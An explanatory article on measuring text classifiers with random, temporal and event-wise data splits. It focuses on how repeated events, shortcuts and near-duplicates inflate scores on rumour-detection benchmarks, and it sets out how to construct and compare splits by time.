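# Testing text classifiers on later periods and unseen events: temporal and event-wise data splits

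## What a test set measures and what a random split assumes

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed list: spam or not spam, true rumour or false rumour, praise or complaint. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. To find out how well a classifier has learned, researchers keep some labelled examples out of its training, called the test set, and count how many it labels correctly. What that count measures depends on how they choose the test set. Commonly they choose it at random from the whole collection, which is a random split. In a temporal split, they train on earlier texts and test on later ones. In an event-wise split, they make sure that texts about the same real-world event, such as a flood or shooting, don't appear in both the training and test sets. The same classifier often scores lower on temporal and event-wise splits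 than on a random split.

### Three sets and three scores

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, formally defined the usual procedure. Researchers divide a labelled collection into a training set, a development set and a test set. They fit the classifier's internal parameters on the training set and use the development set to make the choices that fitting leaves open, such as when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, and prefer whichever of two systems scores higher on it. This definition does not specify how to divide the collection.

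The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Macro-F1 is based on each label's precision (of the texts that received the label, the share that should have) and recall (of the texts that should have received the label, the share that did). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A second formula is also called macro-F1, and Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that the two can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz also checked 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric.

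The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between predicted and correct labels. With two labels, call one of them positive and count true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 for a classifier that gets everything wrong to +1 for a perfect one, and coin tossing has an expected score of 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend it over accuracy and F1 score in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, but note that the formula yields 0/0 when every test text has the same label or the classifier gives every text the same one. This can easily happen when the test set consists of one event.

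All three scores also depend on the mix of labels in the test set, and a new period or event usually brings a new mix. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of true rumours and 60% of false ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 75%, its macro-F1 0.74 and its MCC 0.52. If true rumours make up only a fifth of the test set and those two rates stay the same, accuracy falls to 66%, macro-F1 to 0.63 and MCC to 0.40. Macro recall, the plain average of recall over the labels, is 75% in both cases, which is why Opitz suggests it to researchers who do not know what mix to expect.

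### Independent draws from one distribution

The statistical argument for a random split depends on the assumptions that labelled texts are independent draws from a single joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is a text and Y is its label, and that the texts the classifier will be used on are further draws from the same distribution. If both assumptions hold, test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in use and differs from it only by sampling error. For an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 test texts, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way, and it accounts only for sampling error.

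Posts about one event are not independent. People copy one another, quote the same headline and repeat the same victim's name, and a false claim is false in every post that repeats it. If a researcher splits such posts at random, many test posts will closely resemble a training post with the same label. Datasets for training rumour classifiers have this structure, and newspaper text has it in a milder form. Gorman and Bedrick noticed that in their corpus of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and only once in the test set. A random split by sentence would divide that article between the training and test sets, and they suspect that this is why their experiments produced slightly higher scores under random splits.

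The effect this dependence can have is clearest when the repeated unit is a person. In *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) predicted the severity of post-traumatic stress symptoms, on a scale from 1 to 5, from transcripts of daily video diaries. For one comparison, they took 20 participants and split the same number of diaries in three ways. They compared the results with a baseline that always predicts the average score in the training set.

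| Test diaries | Model's mean error | Baseline's mean error |
|---|---|---|
| chosen at random | 0.520 | 0.660 |
| from people absent from training | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| from later days of the same people | 0.455 | 0.598 |

The model looks useful under the random split, but on new people it does worse than no model at all. The study covers only twenty people and predicts a number rather than a label, but the same reasoning applies when the new cases are events instead of people. The last row shows that the error on later days was *lower* than under the random split. In a further analysis with more participants, predictions for later days captured almost perfectly which people had worse symptoms (a correlation of 0.96) but only weakly when a given person got worse (0.30). The model had largely learned to tell people apart, which still helped on later days because a split by date keeps the same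 people in the training and test sets.

### Three kinds of drift

The other half of the assumption, that all the texts come from a single distribution, fails when the world changes between the training texts and the texts the classifier is later used on. Drift is the general word for such change. The terminology is inconsistent. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found half a dozen names for the same idea and contradictory definitions of the same term. Their division of drift into three types is still current, and Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use nearly the same one.

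In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(X), changes, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the text, stays the same. For example, people might post about a flood in March and a hotel fire in September. The place names and most of the nouns are new, but the correct label for a given sentence would be the same in either month.

In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam, when only a tenth of real mail is spam. Moreno-Torres and colleagues add the condition that P(X|Y) stays fixed, so spam reads the same as before but makes up less of the mail. The probability that a particular message is spam can still change. Suppose a phrase occurs in 40% of spam and in 4% of other mail. By Bayes' rule, a message with that phrase is spam with probability 0.91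 in the training data and 0.53 in the real inbox. A filter that still assigns it a probability of 0.91 will discard a lot of good mail.

In concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same text deserves a different label. Garcia, Abilio and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings*, give the example of "awful", which was associated with "majestic" and "solemn" in the 1850s and with "terrible" and "horrible" by the 1900s. A sentiment classifier trained on the older books would label "an awful spectacle" as positive. Garcia and colleagues also cite work that found shifts in meaning within weeks or even hours. Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard concept drift as the hardest of the three, which makes sense because the old labels are no longer a correct guide to the new texts.

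Researchers disagree about whether the three kinds of drift occur separately. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where P(X) and P(Y|X) change together because they considered it rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Holzinger and Colletti hold that the kinds rarely occur alone. Their view seems closer to the truth for posts about the news, because a new event brings its own vocabulary and its own proportion of false claims. A lower score on later posts is therefore not enough to identify which kind of drift caused it.

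### Twelve posts, divided three ways

A small invented dataset illustrates the difference between the splits. The task is to decide whether the claim in a post is true or false. Each split trains on eight posts and tests on four.

| No. | Date | Event | Post | Label | Random | Temporal | Event-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Mar | flood | Dam above Tarnby has burst, leave now | false | train | train | train |
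| 2 | 3 Mar | flood | Dam above Tarnby has burst, leave now!! | false | **test** | train | train |
| 3 | 10 Apr | shooting | Dan Reyes is the Oakley gunman | false | train | train | **test** |
| 4 | 10 Apr | shooting | Share this: Dan Reyes is the Oakley gunman | false | **test** | train | **test** |
| 5 | 11 Apr | shooting | Police confirm two dead in Oakley | true | train | train | **test** |
| 6 | 12 Apr | shooting | Oakley school to reopen on Monday | true | train | train | **test** |
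| 7 | 2 Jun | train crash | Share this: Velden driver was drunk | false | train | train | train |
| 8 | 3 Jun | train crash | Police confirm nine hurt in Velden | true | **test** | train | train |
| 9 | 1 Sep | hotel fire | Share this: Sella hotel fire was arson | false | train | **test** | train |
| 10 | 2 Sep | hotel fire | Police confirm nobody died in Sella fire | true | **test** | **test** | train |
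| 11 | 4 Sep | flood | Inquiry finds dam above Tarnby never burst | true | train | **test** | train |
| 12 | 5 Sep | hotel fire | Sella hotel fire was an accident | true | train | **test** | train |

Under the random split, a very crude classifier, which copies the label of whichever training post shares the most words with the test post, gets all four test posts right. Post 2 is a near-duplicate of post 1, post 4 repeats post 3 with two words in front, and posts 8 and 10 both match post 5 on "police confirm" and "in". This split is typical, because in 431 of the 495 ways to choose four test posts out of twelve, every event in the test set also appears in training. Such a split measures how well the classifier would label *more posts about these four events*, from the same months.

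Under the temporal split, with the cut in August, the classifier gets two of the four test posts right. It labels post 11 false because the words "dam above Tarnby" and "burst" belonged to a false claim in March, and it labels post 12 false because of a chance match on "was". The share of false posts also falls, from five in eight before the cut to one in four after it. The researcher is measuring performance on whatever people post after August, which includes posts about old events, such as the flood, as well as new ones, such as the hotel fire. Overlap of this kind is common in other dated records. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) found that, with the cut at the 80th percentile of time, 75% of the loans in one dataset and 64% of the learners in another had records on both sides of it. It concludes that a split by date and a split by unit are separate controls,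 and that applying one does not supply the other.

The event-wise split puts every post about the shooting in the test set. The classifier labels posts 4 and 5 correctly because they contain "share this" and "police confirm", phrases that people also used about the crash and the fire. It has no basis for labelling posts 3 and 6, which share no words with any training post. This split measures performance on an event absent from the training data, but it uses posts from June and September to label posts from April, which nobody could have done at the time. To test only on later posts about unseen events, the researcher would keep the August cut and drop post 11 from the test set. Ganesan and colleagues include a similar combined split, which tests on new people on later days.

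Four test posts prove nothing about any real classifier, of course. They only show where the right answers came from.

### Standard splits, random splits and the reply

For a long time, much of language processing used a standard split, a fixed division of the data that researchers shared so that their scores were comparable, rather than splitting at random or deliberately by date. The best-known example comes from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which annotators marked every word with its part of speech. Researchers used sections 00 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for development and 22 to 24 for testing.

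Gorman and Bedrick argued in 2019 that researchers who test on the same sentences for two decades, and mostly publish improvements, will unintentionally fit their systems to those sentences. They tried to rerun nine part-of-speech taggers, got six to work, and closely matched the published scores on the standard split. When they repeated the comparison on twenty random splits of the same proportions, most of the ranking held. But the Stanford tagger, which had beaten LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, was significantly better in only one of the twenty and worse in two. They recommended that anyone who claims a new best system support the claim with repeated random splits and a significance test corrected for the number of trials.

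Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues replied the next year in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020). They agreed that standard splits invite overfitting but rejected random splits as the remedy. They argued that users care how well a system performs on the texts they will give it, and found across seven tasks that a random split of an old corpus overestimates this performance. They recommended several independently collected test sets or, if those aren't available, splits that deliberately make the training and test data differ. They also pointed out that standard splits often follow the order of publication. Shuffling such a corpus therefore removes what little separation in time the standard split had.

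The two papers are partly about different quantities. Repeated random splits are a sensible way to check whether system A beats system B on a given corpus by more than luck, which was Gorman and Bedrick's main concern, but a poor way to find out what either system will score next year. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from four decades and concluded that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. An archivist who has labelled a tenth of a closed collection and wants a classifier to label the rest should use a random split, but a newsroom that wants to sort rumours about the next disaster should not.

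## How repeated events inflate scores under a random split

A newsroom building a rumour classifier would probably start with one of a few public collections of labelled posts. Four are especially popular: Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME, which are mostly in English, and a Chinese collection from Weibo. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) lists twenty papers from 2020 to 2022 that split at least one of them at random. Because of how researchers built these collections, a random split greatly inflates the classifier's score.

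### From one fact-check to eighty labelled posts

Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, describe how these benchmarks are usually built. Researchers start with a verdict on a news story, often from a fact-checking site such as Snopes. They take keywords from the claim, search for posts that contain them, and keep the influential ones. For Twitter16, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Analysis of Emotion in Rumour Threads on Social Media* that the keywords came from the last part of the Snopes page's web address. The collectors then added, deleted and replaced words by hand until the search gave precise results. Because a precise search returns mostly posts about one story, the keywords used to find a post also identify its event.

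The posts then inherit the event's label. Ma, Gao and Wong (2017), in *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*, produced the versions of Twitter15 and Twitter16 that later work uses. They labelled each event as a true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour or non-rumour and gave its posts the same label, except that posts denying a true or false rumour got the opposite label. They set aside a tenth of the posts for tuning and ran three-fold cross-validation on the rest. They don't mention keeping posts about the same event in the same fold.

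The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. Wu and Hooi counted 80 posts about it, all labelled true, of which 78 contain the words "paul walker". If a researcher randomly assigns 70% of the collection to training and 20% to the test set, about 56 of these posts will land in training and 16 in the test set. A classifier that assigns a weight to each word will learn a large weight for "walker" in favour of true, because dozens of training posts with that label contain the word and few or none with other labels do. It will then label nearly all of the 16 test posts correctly.

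The name "Walker" is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not in new situations. Wu and Hooi point out that event keywords are mostly neutral words for places, people and objects. The classifier could learn to associate "walker" with true claims without learning how true claims differ from false ones, and it would then label a hoax about the same actor true. One Twitter15 post mostly complains that nobody cares about the driver who died with Walker, and no fact-checker could rate that complaint true or false. Under a random split, Mu and colleagues found six versions of the post in the training set and four in the test set, and their classifier labeled all four correctly.

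This also happens with events that have far fewer than eighty posts. If an event has six posts and the training share is the same 70%, the chance that none of a test post's five companions is in the training set is about 0.3⁵, or one in 400. Events with more than five posts that share keywords supply over 70% of the posts in both Twitter15 and Twitter16. So for most test posts under a random split, the classifier has almost certainly trained on another post about the same event, usually with the same label.

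### What the three English collections contain

The figures below come from Wu and Hooi. The PHEME figures are for a sample they drew so that the four labels were about equally common and each conversation had at least ten users.

| | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 298 | 182 | 9 |
| Posts | 1,490 | 818 | 973 |
| Average posts per event | 5.0 | 4.5 | 108 |
| Concentration | over 70% of posts in events with more than five | over 70% of posts in events with more than five | 96% of posts in the five largest events |

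An "event" in PHEME is larger than in the other two datasets, which makes PHEME look by far the most repetitive of the three. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) describe how they collected it in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*. They tracked general hashtags and keywords during five breaking news events, including the 2014 hostage siege in a Sydney café. They also followed four specific rumours, such as one that the footballer Michael Essien had Ebola, and kept the posts with many retweets. Journalists then marked each post as a rumour or not, grouped the rumours into stories (one was that Putin faced a palace coup), and judged each story true, false or unverified. The siege alone has 61 stories. A story in PHEME is therefore closer to an event in Twitter15, and the 2,695 rumour posts fall into 250 stories, about eleven posts each.

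Wu and Hooi describe PHEME as labelled post by post, unlike the two Twitter collections. That is correct for the labels that mark whether a post is a rumour, but the label for whether the rumour is true comes from the post's story, much as a Twitter15 post's label comes from its event.

Recognising the event can help a classifier much more with labelling rumours as true, false or unverified than with telling rumours from non-rumours. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) gives the label counts for a later version of PHEME with 6,425 posts, of which 2,402 are rumours. In some events, almost all the rumours have the same label. Of the 229 about a secret Prince concert in Toronto, 222 are false, and of the 284 about the unrest in Ferguson, 266 are unverified. Somebody who read none of the posts but knew which event each belonged to, and always guessed that event's most common label,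 would get 1,693 of the 2,402 rumours right, or 70%. Always answering "true" would get 44%. For telling rumours from non-rumours, the same method would get 67%, against 63% for always answering "non-rumour".

*All-in-one* reports that one of its authors, who was not a journalist, tried to judge the truth of the rumour stories from the five largest events and agreed with the journalists on 60–65% of them. Guessing by event alone is correct for 65% of the rumour posts from those events. One figure counts stories and the other counts posts, but a classifier can clearly get a respectable score on this task without assessing any claims.

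Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, looked for word shortcuts of this kind in many datasets. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, only on the presence of the dataset's 40 most frequent words in each text. They flagged the dataset if the classifier did much better than random guessing. This test flagged Twitter15 and Twitter16 but not PHEME, although the counts above show that PHEME's events carry information about the labels. The problem also occurs outside collections built from fact-checks of single events. In TruthSeeker2023, which was also flagged, nearly all posts that mention a politician other than Trump are labeled false.

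Thibault and colleagues also tested whether the date alone predicts the label, using the first three digits of each post's ID, which reflect when the user posted it. Twitter15 and Twitter16 failed this test too, and they call the problem in these two datasets extreme. A classifier can therefore benefit from any word that dates a post, even one unrelated to the event.

### Merged sources and wrong labels

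Wu and Hooi name two further causes of inflated scores. One is that Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several earlier collections and from verified news accounts to get similar numbers of each label, so different labels came from different sources. In Twitter16, for example, every post from one source is true, and those posts spread very quickly and drew relatively few replies and reposts. A classifier that looks at how a post spread can learn to recognise the source and infer the label from it.

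To see how much the source shortcut could matter, Wu and Hooi trained a random forest without any text, using only the number of replies and reposts each post got and the length of time over which it got them. With four labels of about equal frequency, guessing would score about 25%. The forest scored 44% on Twitter15 and 56% on Twitter16, but only 27% on PHEME, which comes from a single source. No event appeared in both the training and test data, yet on both Twitter datasets the forest beat all eight existing classifiers tested on the same split. Separating events does not remove the source shortcut, so researchers using these two datasets have to deal with it separately.

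The other cause is wrong labels. Snopes had rated a claim about the crash of flight MH17 false because its photograph was fake. The keywords for that event included "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo", and the search also picked up a post that linked to a genuine Reuters photograph. That post was labelled false like the rest. The rule for posts that deny a rumour would not have caught this error, because the post was about a different picture and denied nothing.

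Random labelling mistakes usually lower a test score, because a classifier that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Mistakes that follow the keywords can raise it. A classifier that has learned to answer "false" whenever it meets "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo" is marked right on the Reuters post, while one that correctly recognised the picture as genuine would be marked wrong. Wu and Hooi give this one example and do not estimate how common the problem is.

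### How much of the gap comes from near-duplicates

The most visible kind of repetition is a test post that also appears almost word for word in the training set. If these near-duplicates caused most of the inflation, researchers could delete them and keep splitting at random. The error analysis by Mu and colleagues makes it possible to check whether near-duplicates are the main cause.

They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort posts into two classes, once under a random split and once under a temporal one. For Twitter15 they used 742 of the 1,490 posts. They then counted the test posts that closely resembled a training post, using a Levenshtein distance threshold of 20, which they describe as two or three different words. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Under the random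 split, 35 of the 149 test posts in Twitter15 had a near-duplicate in training, and the classifier labelled all 35 correctly. Under the temporal split, only 3 of 148 test posts had a near-duplicate in training.

Mu and colleagues report how many near-duplicates the classifier got right and wrong, so readers can recompute its accuracy without them. On Twitter15, the classifier got 137 of 149 posts right under the random split. Without the 35 near-duplicates, it got 102 of 114 right, or 89.5%. Under the temporal split, it got 85 of 148 right, or 57.4%, and 84 of 145 without the three near-duplicates. The table gives the same calculation for all four collections. In the last three rows, the first figure covers all test posts and the second excludes those with a near-duplicate in training.

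| | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates, random split | 35 of 149 | 26 of 83 | 181 of 1,161 | 129 of 933 |
| Near-duplicates, temporal split | 3 of 148 | 6 of 82 | 39 of 1,161 | 41 of 933 |
| Accuracy, random split | 91.9% → 89.5% | 94.0% → 93.0% | 87.1% → 86.1% | 93.0% → 92.4% |
| Accuracy, temporal split | 57.4% → 57.9% | 58.5% → 57.9% | 74.1% → 73.6% | 89.4% → 89.7% |
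| Drop, in points | 34.5 → 31.5 | 35.4 → 35.1 | 13.0 → 12.5 | 3.6 → 2.7 |

Removing near-duplicates reduces the drop only slightly, by 3 of 34.5 points on Twitter15 and by 0.5 of 13 points on PHEME.

This way of counting may understate the effect of near-duplicates. It assumes that, without their twins in training, the 35 Twitter15 posts would have been as easy to classify as the other 114, most of which probably still shared an event with the training set. If the classifier had instead got 57.4% of the 35 right, matching its accuracy under the temporal split, its accuracy under the random split would be about 82%, and the drop would shrink from 34.5 points to 24.5. The same assumption for PHEME reduces the drop from 13 points to about 10. Even if the classifier had got all 35 Twitter15 posts wrong, it would have scored 102 out of 149, or 68%, still 11 points above the temporal result. Near-duplicates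 explain some of the gap on these two collections, but most of it has another source.

The exact figures are only a rough guide, because some of the gap may reflect a harder test set. The random and temporal test sets contain different posts, and in Twitter15 they also have different mixes of labels, about half and half under the random split but 52 against 96 under the temporal one.

The distance threshold also errs in both directions. In the invented posts about the Oakley shooting, "Dan Reyes is the Oakley gunman" and "Oakley shooter named as Dan Reyes" make the same claim but are more than 20 edits apart, so the count would miss the pair. "Police confirm two dead in Oakley" and "Police confirm nine hurt in Velden" concern different events but are only 13 edits apart, so they would count as near-duplicates. A measure that recognised rewording would probably raise the count of repeated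 posts and shrink the remaining gap.

In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested a linear classifier that used both the words of a post and facts about its author, such as the number of followers. On Twitter15, with all four labels, it scored 73.9% under a random split and 41.3% under a temporal one. With only the facts about the author, it scored 38.3% and 37.5%. Without the text, the random split's advantage also disappeared on Twitter16. For this classifier, nearly all of the inflation therefore came from the wording of the posts. Exact and near-exact copies explain only a small part of it, so the rest most likely comes from names and phrases shared by different posts about the same event.

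Mu, Song and colleagues suggest filtering out events with multiple posts, or reporting accuracy only on test posts that have no similar post in training. The calculation above is a version of the second suggestion, and BERT still scores 89.5% on Twitter15. At least when similarity is judged by a threshold on character edits, this is a poor substitute for keeping each event within a single split.

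Deleting copies makes more sense where the copies are the main problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that 35.2% of the test set in a widely used collection of scanned documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. For specifications, which tend to follow a template, the figure was 82%. The rate for the validation (development) set was almost the same, at 35.4%, so drawing another random split would not have helped. The audit's remedy was to find and remove the duplicates.

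Practice in rumour classification remains mixed. *CausalMamba* (2025) gives only the proportions of its Twitter15 split, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. It calls a single post with its replies and reposts an "event", so a reader could easily mistake a split between such "events" for a split between news stories. *C³T* (2026) uses PHEME, and its main test keeps all conversations about a held-out event out of both training and development. The stated purpose is to stop event names, hashtags, places, users and recurring claims from leaking into the test.

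## How to build a split by time

Splitting by date removes much of this repetition and requires only a timestamp for each text, so nobody has to decide which posts belong to the same event. The researcher still has several choices to make, one of which changed a simple classifier's macro-F1 by 15 points on Twitter15.

### From timestamps to three sets

A labelled text can have separate dates for posting, collection and labelling. The posting date is usually the right one to sort by, since it limits which events and expressions the author could have known about. The collection date can be useless. Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*, use a dataset whose collectors identified people affected by Hurricane Sandy and then downloaded their tweets from before, during and after the storm, so even the tweets posted before the storm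 have collection dates after it. Texts that people keep editing are also hard to date. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, point out that dating a Wikipedia article by its first version puts later edits in the earlier period.

The labelling date determines when a text could first have served as training data. If a fact-checker takes three weeks to rate a claim, nobody could have trained on that label during those weeks. A strict split therefore excludes from the training set any post that was still unlabelled at the cutoff date.

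The labelling date also affects which kinds of drift a split can reveal. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) studies reader comments at a large German newspaper, where staff accept or reject each comment before it appears. If the newspaper adopted a stricter policy, the labels would change from that day on, and a temporal split would show this as concept drift. *Narratives to Numbers* (Hartley, 2025) uses newspaper articles from 1900 to 2012 that teams of researchers labelled for a single audit. Because all the labels come from the same project, splitting the articles by date mostly tests changes in the articles.

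Once the texts are in date order, the researcher splits them into consecutive blocks. For Twitter15 and PHEME, Mu and colleagues used the earliest 70% of posts for training, the next 10% for development and the last 20% for testing. In Twitter15 this gives 519, 75 and 148 posts. Splitting by number of posts makes the size of each set predictable, but the test period can be very short. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) divides a hate speech dataset by date. The training tweets run from September 2013 to 3 March 2015, and all 1,475 test tweets come from the following eleven days. A score on such a test set depends heavily on what people were discussing during those days.

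The development set has to come from before the test period. Otherwise, information from the future influences the choices researchers make with it. Agarwal and Nenkova set aside 20% of each training period for development. They also tried taking development data from the test year, as some earlier studies had done, and found that this could exaggerate the benefit of retraining on newer data.

The last step is to look for reposts that cross the boundary between the training and test sets, for example with the edit-distance count that Mu and colleagues used. Reporting the score with and without these reposts is more informative than deleting them all from the test set, which would be too strict for some purposes because a newsroom will see old rumours again.

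### One cut or several, forwards or backwards

The standard temporal split trains on earlier texts and tests on later ones. A backward split does the reverse, which suits a researcher who wants to apply a classifier to an archive older than the labelled data. Hartley, for example, trains a classifier for articles about economic policy uncertainty on the audited articles, then applies it to newspapers from 1800 to 1964. However, the paper's temporal split runs forward, with training and development articles from 1900–2005 and test articles from 2006–2012, so it gives little evidence of how well the classifier handles nineteenth-century newspapers.

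A backward split, which trains on later texts and tests on earlier ones, can help show whether losses depend only on distance in time. If they do, forward and backward splits should give similar results. Justen and colleagues found large losses going forward and small or no losses going backward. They suggest that news coverage has a "memory", in that later stories build on earlier ones and keep their vocabulary. Training data from later comments would then include many of the older words, while training data from earlier comments would lack the new ones.

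A single cut by date does not work for some datasets. In Twitter16 and Weibo, the rumours and non-rumours come from periods that do not overlap. If, for example, all the rumours dated from January to May and all the non-rumours from June to October, with equal numbers each month, the last 20% of posts would all be non-rumours. Mu and colleagues therefore used a split stratified by class. They sorted the rumours and non-rumours separately by date, divided each list into its first 70%, next 10% and last 20%, and merged the matching parts. In the example, the test set would contain the rumours from May and the non-rumours from October.

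Stratifying guarantees both labels in the test set, but the May rumours are older than every non-rumour in training, so the split no longer simulates predicting the future. Any word that dates a post to before June also still reveals its label. When the two labels come from periods that don't overlap, a stratified split is a compromise, and no split by date can make up for the missing overlap.

A paper should say whether its temporal split is stratified, because the choice can change the results. On Twitter15, where both kinds of split are possible, stratifying lowered the macro-F1 of a logistic regression, which gives each word or phrase a weight, from 56.4 to 41.4. Mu and colleagues report that the two splits gave similar results, though this holds only for BERT, which scored 52.9 under the ordinary split and 52.8 under the stratified one.

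A single cut also measures performance on only one particular future. *Wild-Time*, a benchmark by Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), includes both a fixed cut and a moving one. One of its tasks is to assign news headlines from 2012 to 2018 to a category, with the fixed cut in 2015. Under the moving version, the researcher updates the classifier at each time step i and tests it on the next K steps. If R(i, j) is the accuracy at step j of the classifier trained up to step i, and there are T steps, the two summary scores are

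average = (1/TK) Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i, j) and worst = (1/T) Σᵢ minⱼ R(i, j),

where j runs from i + 1 to i + K. The second score averages the worst result after each update, which matters to anyone who cannot afford a bad month. The benchmark keeps only the 11 headline categories that appear in every year, so neither version tests what happens when a new category emerges.

Relying on one temporal cut is risky, as an example from outside text classification shows. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tests models that predict clicks and measures them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. Its simplest model scored 0.7455 under a random split, 0.7320 just after one temporal cut and 0.7457 just after another. A researcher who had tried only the second cut would have concluded that random splitting did not inflate the score.

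With a moving cut, the researcher must also decide whether to keep the old training data. Holzinger and Colletti use an expanding window, in which each new model trains on everything up to its date. This matches what many organisations do, but the later models have more data as well as newer data. A sliding window drops the oldest texts and keeps the training set the same size. Agarwal and Nenkova train each model on a single period, after reducing all periods to the size of the smallest.

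The researcher can also leave a gap between the training and test periods. A few days removes many reposts and replies, and three weeks would match the slow fact-checker above. Longer gaps show how the classifier performs if nobody retrains it. In the sentiment dataset that Ushio and Camacho-Collados use, the training tweets end in 2016 and the test tweets begin in 2018.

### Comparing on the same test set

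The difference between a classifier's scores under a random split and a temporal one may reflect more than the effect of time, because the two splits have different test sets and one may be harder. Hartley's random test set has 1,040 articles from the whole period since 1900, and the temporal one has 818 from the last seven years.

One of Agarwal and Nenkova's experiments shows the size of this problem. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to find the names of people, places and organisations in tweets, and measured its performance with F1 scores.

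| Training tweets from | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| 2015 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2016 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| 2017 | 68.6 | 78.3 |

All four models score about ten points higher on the later year because the 2019 tweets were easier for them. The effect of the training period is visible within a column, where the test tweets stay the same and the scores differ by at most 1.5 points.

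Agarwal and Nenkova distinguish deterioration from adaptation. Let M(i, j) be the score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j. Deterioration is the average of M(i, j+1) − M(i, j). It tracks one model across later test periods, so it mixes drift with differences in test difficulty. Adaptation is the average of M(i+1, j) − M(i, j), which compares older and newer training data on the same test. They recommend filling in the whole grid of scores because a single test year can be unusual. For example, Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names.

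A control design applies the same principle to the comparison between random and temporal splits. The researcher trains two classifiers on equal amounts of data, one from before the test period and one from a mixture of periods, and tests both on the same texts. Justen and colleagues did this with 20 months of newspaper comments:

1. They reserved the last eight months, from November 2019 to June 2020, for evaluation.
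2. They used the comments from before that period as the first training set.
3. They drew a second training set of the same size at random from all 20 months, as the control.
4. They removed the comments in the control set from the evaluation set, then tested both classifiers on what was left.

The monthly results show the benefit of a control. The classifier trained only on earlier comments fell 18 points, from an F1 of 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020. The control classifier fell 12 points over the same months, from 0.693 to 0.572, so only the difference of about 6 points clearly comes from the choice of training period. The true effect of outdated training data may be larger, because the control classifier was partly outdated too: only 32.7% of the control comments came from the evaluation period.

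Other studies build the control set differently, and the share of it that comes from the test period varies.

| Study | Training set from before the test period | Control training set | Share of control set from test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justen and colleagues | comments from the first 12 months | random sample of all 20 months | 33% |
| Pramanick and colleagues | all tweets from the first half of the time span | tweets from both halves | about half |
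| Ushio and Camacho-Collados | the original training tweets | those tweets plus three-quarters of the test tweets, sampled down to the original size | about 17% to 46%, depending on the task |

Ushio and Camacho-Collados rotate which quarter of the test tweets they hold back, so they score every test tweet in both conditions. The range in the last column follows from the sizes of their datasets. They found little or no loss from older training data in topic and sentiment classification. But the control sets for these two tasks had the smallest shares of test-period tweets, about 22% and 17%, which could be too little recent data to reveal a real effect.

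The mix of labels needs checking as well. In the hate speech task, the earlier training set contained fewer hateful tweets than the control set. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados gave both sets the same mix, the control set's average advantage fell from 5.2% to 3.1%.

Test sets of different sizes can also distort the comparison between random and temporal splits. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) found that one model's MCC was 2.72 times as high under a random split as under a temporal one, but only 1.75 times as high once the two test sets were the same size. It also warns against such ratios, which become huge when the temporal score is close to zero. Another model's ratio was 28.9 because its temporal score was only 0.001. The difference between the scores is easier to interpret.

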